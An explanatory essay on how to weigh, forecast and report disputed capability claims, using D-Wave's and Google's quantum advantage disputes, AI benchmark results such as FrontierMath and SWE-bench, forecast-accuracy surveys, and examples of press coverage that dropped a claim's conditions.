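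Partly refuted claims are hard to count as either upheld or refuted. In October 2025, a team reported simulating interacting electrons on a trapped-ion machine "beyond exact classical simulation". A classical algorithm published the following April reproduced the part of the experiment without interactions, but would need around 10²⁵ samples to reproduce the interacting part. D-Wave's 2024 claim has similarly been refuted for some lattices but not others. It is best to forecast each part of such a claim separately.

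Finally, the one-year condition excludes newer claims even if they have already failed, as IBM's sampling circuit of July 2026 did within weeks. If the count included new claims as soon as they failed but made the others wait a year, the failure rate would be too high. One claim still waiting is IBM's 19-second sampling run, which *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) reported in September. It will be eligible in the autumn of 2027.

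### Updating on new evidence

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a vendor is about to claim that its new processor simulates a certain magnet faster than any published classical program. Before hearing anything from the vendor, a forecaster gives this a 30% chance of being true.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true:

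new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% |
| The vendor announces the result | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Outsiders try their best programs and cannot keep up | 6 | 3.86 | 79% |

The ratio for the announcement is low because vendors often announce leads that they wrongly believe they have. If a vendor would announce a real lead 90% of the time and an illusory one 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. An interview or a second press release then adds almost nothing, since either would follow the first announcement whether or not the claim is true.

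Publishing the test problems and the machine's answers should count for more, because a vendor that expected its claim to fail would have a reason to keep them private. LaRose credits Google's release of its circuits and samples with speeding up the attacks on its 2019 claim.

The outside test's result depends much more on whether the claim is true. Suppose the machine stays ahead in 90% of such tests if the claim is true, and in 15% if it is false but the testers miss a faster program. The ratio is then 90/15, or 6. If the machine had lost, the estimate would have fallen from 39% to about 7%, because a loss has a probability of 10% if the claim is true and 85% if it is false.

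A starting probability from the table above already accounts for the announcement, because every claim in the table was public. Multiplying by 1.5 for the press release would count the announcement twice.

Two outside tests can share the same error. A second, fully independent test that also had a ratio of 6 would raise the estimate from 79% to 96%. But suppose both teams used the same outdated classical program. If the claim is false, the machine probably won the first test because of that program, so it will probably win the second too, perhaps 80% of the time. If the claim is true, it will still win 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the estimate rises only to 81%.

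Shared flaws are common. Two evaluators who rerun an AI benchmark whose answers have leaked will both get the same inflated score. Two checks of a quantum processor's accuracy may both assume that errors on large circuits behave as they do on small ones. Hangleiter defends the random-circuit experiments on the grounds that their teams extrapolated in different ways, from smaller circuits and from simplified full-size ones, and got consistent answers. This is better than repeating one method, although both extrapolations still assume that most errors are local. Before multiplying, a forecaster should ask what single mistake could have produced both results.

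### Quantum claims and AI scores over time

A claim of quantum advantage compares a fixed quantum result with classical methods that keep improving. The time classical computers needed for Sycamore's task, for example, kept falling. Once classical methods overtake the quantum result, the claim does not recover.

An AI benchmark normally has a fixed set of problems, and each new model is another chance to solve them. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI revised the benchmark in between, but that explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty, as in the benchmark as a whole, and no model could score on them, removing them would have raised the 5% only to about 9%.

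In April 2025, Epoch AI scored the released o3 at 10% on FrontierMath, against OpenAI's figure of 25%. By the end of the year, the best score by any model was 40.7%. A forecaster who took Epoch's result as a sign that 25% was years away would have been right that the released o3 fell short of it, but wrong within eight months about AI in general. The later scores don't make OpenAI's figure a better description of o3, but for anyone planning for 2026, what AI could soon do mattered more than o3's score.

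The contrast between the fields has limits, because an AI lab's claim to have the best model is also a comparison with rivals that keep improving, and it usually goes out of date faster than a quantum record. Quantum machines improve too. *QSim-Arena* (2026), a system for tracking simulations on quantum and classical computers, treats advantage as a comparison between "two moving targets". By IBM's account, the lead on BlueQubit's peaked circuits changed hands repeatedly. In November 2025, IBM's hardware began to pull ahead of BlueQubit's classical methods, but within days a classical program by IBM researchers beat both. In December, better-calibrated hardware took under 12 minutes to solve a larger circuit that was estimated to take almost four months classically. By February, new classical methods were ahead again.

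It helps to forecast separately whether a particular result will hold up and whether the field's general claim will. The 2019 Sycamore claim did not hold up, but later random-circuit experiments have strengthened the general claim that quantum computers can outperform classical ones on some tasks.

### How accurate AI benchmark forecasts have been

A sceptic who rejects every vendor's claim avoids believing false ones but also dismisses real progress. Forecasts let us measure both kinds of error.

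One good record of forecasts comes from a survey that Dean and Lifland helped to run (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error |
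|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

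Four of the five forecasts were too low. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. When overestimates are offset against underestimates, it was 6.6 points too low on average. A forecast of no progress would have missed by 30 points on average.

The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated the scores partly because they didn't extend the existing trend, and partly because many expected labs to hide high scores. That suspicion was reasonable but made the forecast worse. A security team that relied on the forecast would have planned for models that solve 62% of such tasks and faced models that solve 82%.

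The median FrontierMath forecast was within one percentage point of the result, even though its starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's disputed o3 announcement.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because the benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI doubts this, citing error rates of 5% to 10% and noting that various models had between them solved 87% of the problems. But if the error rate was about 16%, as OpenAI's audit suggests, no model could have scored 88% without memorising some answers.

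The same people did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks:

- They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue. The figure was $30.4 billion.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.
- They gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in three areas. All three ratings rose.

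A common way to score such probabilities is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts for the three risk ratings scored 0.26 on average, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes habitual doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of vendors' claims turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives every claim 10% averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim 50%. Giving every claim 90% averages 0.49, and giving every claim 40% averages 0.24. Habitual doubt scores better than habitual belief in this example, but it would score worse if most claims were true.

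The survey is limited evidence about forecasters in general. It covers a single year, and progress on one benchmark tends to accompany progress on the others. AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. If even this group's benchmark forecasts were slightly too low, forecasts from people less enthusiastic about AI might have been much too low.

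Some forecasts were too high. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the group's later review, reports that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. But OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up software research less than predicted. The group attributes most of the shortfall in research speedup to having overestimated the effect in early 2025, so its starting estimate was wrong as well as the trend.

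### Wording the question

Better wording could have prevented or reduced problems with several of the survey's questions. A question about a disputed capability should specify the following points before anyone estimates a probability.

- Who measures. The question should name one source, and say what happens if that source publishes nothing. The RE-Bench result came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Newer models might have scored higher, but had no published result. The source's labels need care too. PostQuantum points out that the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists IBM's three results of July 2026 as active candidates for further testing, so a listing there does not confirm an advantage.
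- On which version. This covers the model, the harness and the benchmark. It also covers categories that a company controls. The survey's fourth question about OpenAI's risk ratings had no answer, because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.
- By when. One date should apply to the result and a later one to its publication. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% as the year's best OSWorld score and afterwards corrected it to 72.6%. A question should also say whether a lead has to exist on a certain day or at any time before it. For BlueQubit's circuits, those two versions would have had different answers.
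- What happens if the benchmark changes. The simplest rule is to use the old version while anyone still reports it, then the new one if no more than a stated share of the problems has changed, and otherwise to cancel the question.
- Where the boundaries are. A prediction market called *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* ruled that a score exactly on a boundary would count towards the higher range. Its organisers had to open it with new ranges because scores had already outgrown those of an earlier market.
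- What the words mean. The revenue question asked for annualised revenue, but of 33 written explanations, only nine clearly used that measure. It also gave a starting figure that was months out of date. METR (2025) worked with specialists to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of computing power, and still found signs that forecasters had read it differently. A cheap precaution is to have a few people explain the question in their own words before it opens.

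An AI question that follows these rules might read: "Will the official SWE-Marathon leaderboard show a score of 75% or more by 31 July 2027, for a model that the public could use on 30 June 2027? If the organisers change more than a tenth of the tasks, the question is cancelled." Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 53.1% on that leaderboard in the autumn of 2026.

For D-Wave's simulation claim, the question could be "By 31 December 2027, will researchers outside D-Wave publish a classical method, other than matrix product states, whose median correlation error is no higher than the annealer's? The test is the 54-spin cubic lattice with two-valued couplings, in 20-nanosecond runs." A "no" could mean that every method failed or that nobody tried, so a second question should cover whether anyone outside D-Wave will publish an attempt.

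## Reporting a disputed claim

Most people learn about a capability claim from the news and never see the paper behind it. Reporters covered D-Wave's 2013 and 2025 claims very differently, and much of the difference came from whether they asked anyone who worked on the rival method.

### The 3,600-fold figure

The New York Times covered McGeoch's test of the D-Wave Two in *A Quantum Computer Aces Its Test* (2013), a week before she presented it. The story was fairly careful: it limited its claim about the machine's speed to "at least a few particular uses", mentioned that the machine was compared with IBM software, and quoted McGeoch's warning that "there is no sense in which this is the definitive statement". Physics Today's short summary of the story, *Quantum computer beats conventional PC in speed test* (2013), added that she had worked as a consultant for D-Wave. Someone who read only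 the Times headline would have learned that the machine had passed a test, but not what it was compared with.

Other outlets repeated the number without its conditions. BBC News' *Nasa buys into 'quantum' computer* described the machine as "said to be up to 3,600 times faster than conventional computers". The hedges "said to be" and "up to" are honest, but a reader can't tell from them which software or problem the figure refers to. BBC News changed the story six days later but kept the figure. The word "dominates" in TechSpot's *Quantum computer dominates traditional PC in head to head battle* doesn't fit with the text, where TechSpot warned that D-Wave had optimised its machine for this kind of work and passed on an outside researcher's idea for a fairer test.

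A less favourable comparison had been public since April. Troyer, Lidar and their co-workers had found that simulated annealing on an ordinary computer beat the earlier D-Wave One, and Aaronson complained in May that most press reports ignored this. The result concerned an older chip, so it didn't refute the new figure, but it gave reporters good reason to ask about that figure. *Nature* did, and its story, reprinted as Scientific American's *Google and NASA Snap Up Quantum Computer D-Wave Two* (2013), gave the 3,600-fold figure and then quoted Lidar: "Every problem we have tested can still be solved faster on classical computers."

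Writers repeated the figure for years and gradually described the computer that D-Wave's machine had beaten as more powerful than it was. Gizmodo's *The Quantum D-Wave 2 Is 3,600 Times Faster than a Super Computer* appeared in 2014. The World Economic Forum (2015) and SiliconANGLE's *Google claims a giant leap forward in quantum computing* (2015) also repeated the number.

| Source | Year | The rival, as described |
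|---|---|---|
| *A Quantum Computer Aces Its Test* | 2013 | IBM software on "a high-performance machine" |
| BBC News | 2013 | "conventional computers" |
| Gizmodo | 2014 | A "Super Computer" in the headline, workstations in the text |
| World Economic Forum | 2015 | A desktop computer, and one sentence later a "state-of-the-art supercomputer" |
| SiliconANGLE | 2015 | "the most powerful" supercomputer |

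McGeoch and Wang had run each rival program on one processor core. Writers came to describe that core as a supercomputer, though none of them needed to lie. Each only had to replace a description with a slightly grander one, and readers could not tell from the number that anything had changed.

Headlines then became negative. In January 2014, New Scientist's *Google's quantum computer flunks landmark speed test* returned to the 3,600-fold claim and explained that nobody had optimised the desktop computer's program for the problem. That correction was useful, but the headline apparently referred to a test by Rønnow and colleagues, who used a machine owned by Lockheed Martin, not Google's. Scientific American's *Quantum Computer Fails Speed Test* covered the same work when *Science* published it. Someone who read only the headline would have missed Troyer's summary: "This does not mean the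 device cannot have quantum speedup." He had found only that there was no speedup on the random problems he tested.

### March 2025

When D-Wave announced its simulation result on 12 March 2025, several outlets reported the objections the same day. Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage, but some physicists are not convinced* and SiliconANGLE's *D-Wave claims to have achieved 'quantum supremacy' at last, but others disagree* (2025) both put the claim and the doubt in the headline. Someone who read only these headlines would know that the claim was disputed, but not which parts of it. The same is true of Scientific American's *Controversial 'Quantum Advantage' Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave*, another *Nature* story.

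Science News' *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer* leaned further towards the critics. Its headline could suggest that a classical machine had matched the whole result, but the article makes clear that it matched only a subset. Slashdot's headline, *D-Wave claims quantum supremacy, beating traditional computers*, left out the dispute, but the summary quoted Miles Stoudenmire, one of Tindall's co-authors, telling D-Wave to "try again".

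According to Science News, the D-Wave team had posted its preprint about a year earlier, which gave other groups time to work on it. Tindall's group posted its answer on 7 March, five days before the announcement, so reporters could ask each side about a specific result. The replies were more informative than general enthusiasm or doubt. King, for example, correctly told *Nature* that the challengers had done "a subset of what we did".

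Some reporters also found outside experts whose views didn't fit either camp. Frank Verstraete of the University of Cambridge told Physics World that D-Wave had historically been "the absolute champions at overselling", but that it now seemed to be doing something nobody else could reproduce. He also thought the problem was not very interesting as physics.

The coverage still described the baseline poorly. Science News reported that the challengers had found a way for a supercomputer to solve part of the problem in just over two hours, while SiliconANGLE, citing New Scientist, reported that they had used a regular laptop for two hours. One article put the time a supercomputer would need to match D-Wave at "hundreds of thousands of years", another at almost a million and a third at "millions". Of these five reports, only Slashdot's mentioned matrix product states, the method the estimate applied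 to.

### Critics have press offices too

The Flatiron Institute is a division of the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of science. When *Science* published the institute's challenge in May 2026, the foundation announced that the work "overturns" the claim of quantum supremacy. Tindall and colleagues are more restrained in their abstract, where they report "state-of-the-art accuracies" with modest computing resources.

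The paper covers three of D-Wave's four kinds of lattice, and only fine-grained couplings. The foundation's release lists the three lattices but doesn't mention that the paper left out the fourth and the two-valued couplings. It refers to systems of "hundreds" of qubits on square, cubic or diamond lattices, although the paper's largest cubic lattice has 54. It also never names D-Wave, so a reader who wanted the company's answer would first have to find out which company to ask.

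The foundation also overstates the laptop's role in its release. Near the top, it credits the researchers with solving the problem on a personal laptop, but further down it says the laptop handled "many of the initial calculations". The timings in the paper come from a server processor and a professional graphics card. Much the same thing happened at D-Wave in 2025, when the press release for a fairly careful paper left out the paper's conditions.

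Some trade sites passed on whichever version they received. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Dynamics Advance Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* reused the foundation's text, while Quantum Computing Report's *D-Wave systematically rebuts Flatiron claims, reaffirming beyond-classical simulation milestones* took the company's side. Depending on which headline they saw, readers would think the claim had been refuted or upheld. Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* clearly explains the method and where it beat the annealer, but omits D-Wave's reply and the untested cases. Two smaller investment sites were more exact about the scope. ForkLog wrote that "at least some tasks" were within reach of classical computers, and Parameter wrote that the new approach could replicate "aspects of" the problem.

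D-Wave replied on 26 May with a statement headed "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands". The company accurately listed what the challengers had left out, and it named the method behind its million-year estimate, a method it had not named in March 2025. But "stands" is as sweeping as "overturns", since classical methods had by then caught up on some of the lattices. Baratz, the chief executive, who had said in 2025 that the result was "without question", added that "we should all hold ourselves to a higher standard when communicating scientific results".

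D-Wave also sent the statement to the US securities regulator, attached to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a form companies use to give news to all investors at once. D-Wave "furnished" the statement instead of filing it, which exempts the statement from one kind of liability for misleading claims, though general rules against fraud still apply. The regulator doesn't check the physics in either case, so submitting the statement adds little to the evidence.

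D-Wave's shares fell 5.4% that day, according to Parameter, which linked the fall to the dispute. They had risen by nearly 50% over the two previous sessions, so some investors may have been taking profits. Moadel (2026) reports in *D-Wave Declines 9% as Quantum Stocks Reverse Monday's Surge* that the shares fell 9% in a day in November. Quantum shares had soared the day before on news about Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. A price that moves this much on unrelated news is a very poor measure of whether a scientific claim is true.

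### What each side stands to gain

The interests in this dispute are fairly easy to list:

- D-Wave sells the machines, and its value depends on what investors believe about them. Boardroom Alpha, a company-data service, puts that value at $10.8 billion, so each 1% move in the share price is worth about $100 million.
- King and Lanting work for D-Wave. Juan Carrasquilla, who praised the result in *Nature*'s story, is at a university but co-wrote the paper, as the story disclosed.
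- Lidar called the result a breakthrough and was not involved in it. He works with a D-Wave machine and has collaborated with the company before.
- Tindall and colleagues declare no competing interests, but they develop classical simulation software, and the foundation's release promotes it. Stoudenmire was open about the appeal of a famous target: "Why not pick this one that has a big claim attached to it?"
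- Kshetrimayum and colleagues, who reviewed such disputes in March 2026, work for a company that develops tensor-network software and benefits if classical methods look strong.

Nearly all the claims made about this dispute come from parties with an interest in it, but an interest doesn't make a claim false. Tindall's group correctly says that its errors on diamond lattices were lower than the annealer's, and D-Wave correctly says that the group never attempted the biclique.

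A stake in the outcome is a reason to give the announcement itself little weight, but it doesn't affect a calculation that someone else can repeat. It can also help a reporter decide what to check, because people with a stake tend to choose comparisons that favor them and look hard for flaws in other people's. D-Wave was the best source on what the Flatiron paper had left out, and the Flatiron group was the best source on which classical methods D-Wave had not tried.

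### From Meta's results table to the news

Claims made at AI launches lose their conditions in the same way, often before a reporter is involved. In October 2026, Meta claimed that its Muse Wonder models delivered state-of-the-art performance on agent tasks, summarizing a results table that was more mixed.

That summary left out that Meta had picked the rivals and that its models led in only half of the rows. In most of the rows where Meta led, the top model was the version that requires a subscription.

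The report of the launch on a Korean developers' forum went through the table row by row and so included these conditions. This took no special access or expertise. A reporter who copied the summary sentence would have left them all out, even with "Meta says" in front.

Naming the test helps, but a report can still omit important details. In September, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an earlier Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, "Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall". That is much easier to check than "state-of-the-art", but the headline does not mention that most outsiders could not use the model tested, or which version of the index produced the score.

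### A working order for a reporter on deadline

1. Find the paper or results table behind the release. Compare its title and abstract with the release, and look for verbs that have become stronger and conditions that have disappeared. For the Simons release, this would have taken about ten minutes. If there was an earlier preprint, search for replies to it.
2. Ask what the baseline was and who tuned it. "A supercomputer" is only half an answer, because the program matters at least as much as the machine. For an AI model, ask which version of the rival the lab ran, on what settings, and whether the public can use the lab's own version.
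3. Call someone who builds the rival method. A general expert on quantum computing may not know how fast a good classical program is. Ask what they would run on this problem and how long it would take, and ask about their interests too. The best person may be unable to talk. In June 2013, Troyer could not comment on Aaronson's blog because of an embargo, so it is worth having a second name.
4. Say what nobody has tested, close to the claim itself. Each side will usually supply the other's omissions. Read D-Wave's list to the Flatiron group, and the other way round, and report what neither disputes.
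5. Return to the story later. People in these disputes often make predictions with a date attached. In 2014, D-Wave's Colin Williams told Scientific American that results "in the next six months or so" would show the machine beating a classical annealer. In March 2025, Stoudenmire said that his team was trying to cover all of D-Wave's simulations and believed it would work. The version in *Science* 14 months later added large diamond lattices but still had no biclique. Both predictions deserved a follow-up call.

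If a reporter has time for only one call, the third step is probably the most valuable. It set *Nature*'s May 2013 story apart from most of the others. The fifth step is the easiest to skip because old claims are seldom news, but old articles stay online and other writers copy from them. A dated note at the top of a 2013 story might have stopped the 3,600-fold figure from resurfacing in 2015.

### Two sentences rewritten

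On the day of D-Wave's 2025 announcement, SiliconANGLE reported the company's claim that "the most powerful classical supercomputer" would need almost a million years to reach the same outcome. A more accurate version is not much longer:

> D-Wave estimates that one standard simulation method would need almost a million years on a top supercomputer to match its machine on the largest problems, but newer methods have matched it on some smaller ones.

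This makes clear that the figure is an estimate from a particular method. Readers can also see what the dispute is about without the term "matrix product states", which can come later in the article.

The AI example is QbitAI's headline about GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath: "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The score was for a single set of problems, and plenty of mathematics remains unsolved. A reporter could write:

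> In July 2025, the best AI model scored about 5% on one of the hardest mathematics tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6%, and the test can no longer rank the leading models.

The writer should then add that the set has only about 40 problems and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected faulty ones between the two scores. The rewritten version is less dramatic than the original but arguably more impressive, because readers can see how much the models have improved and how quickly.
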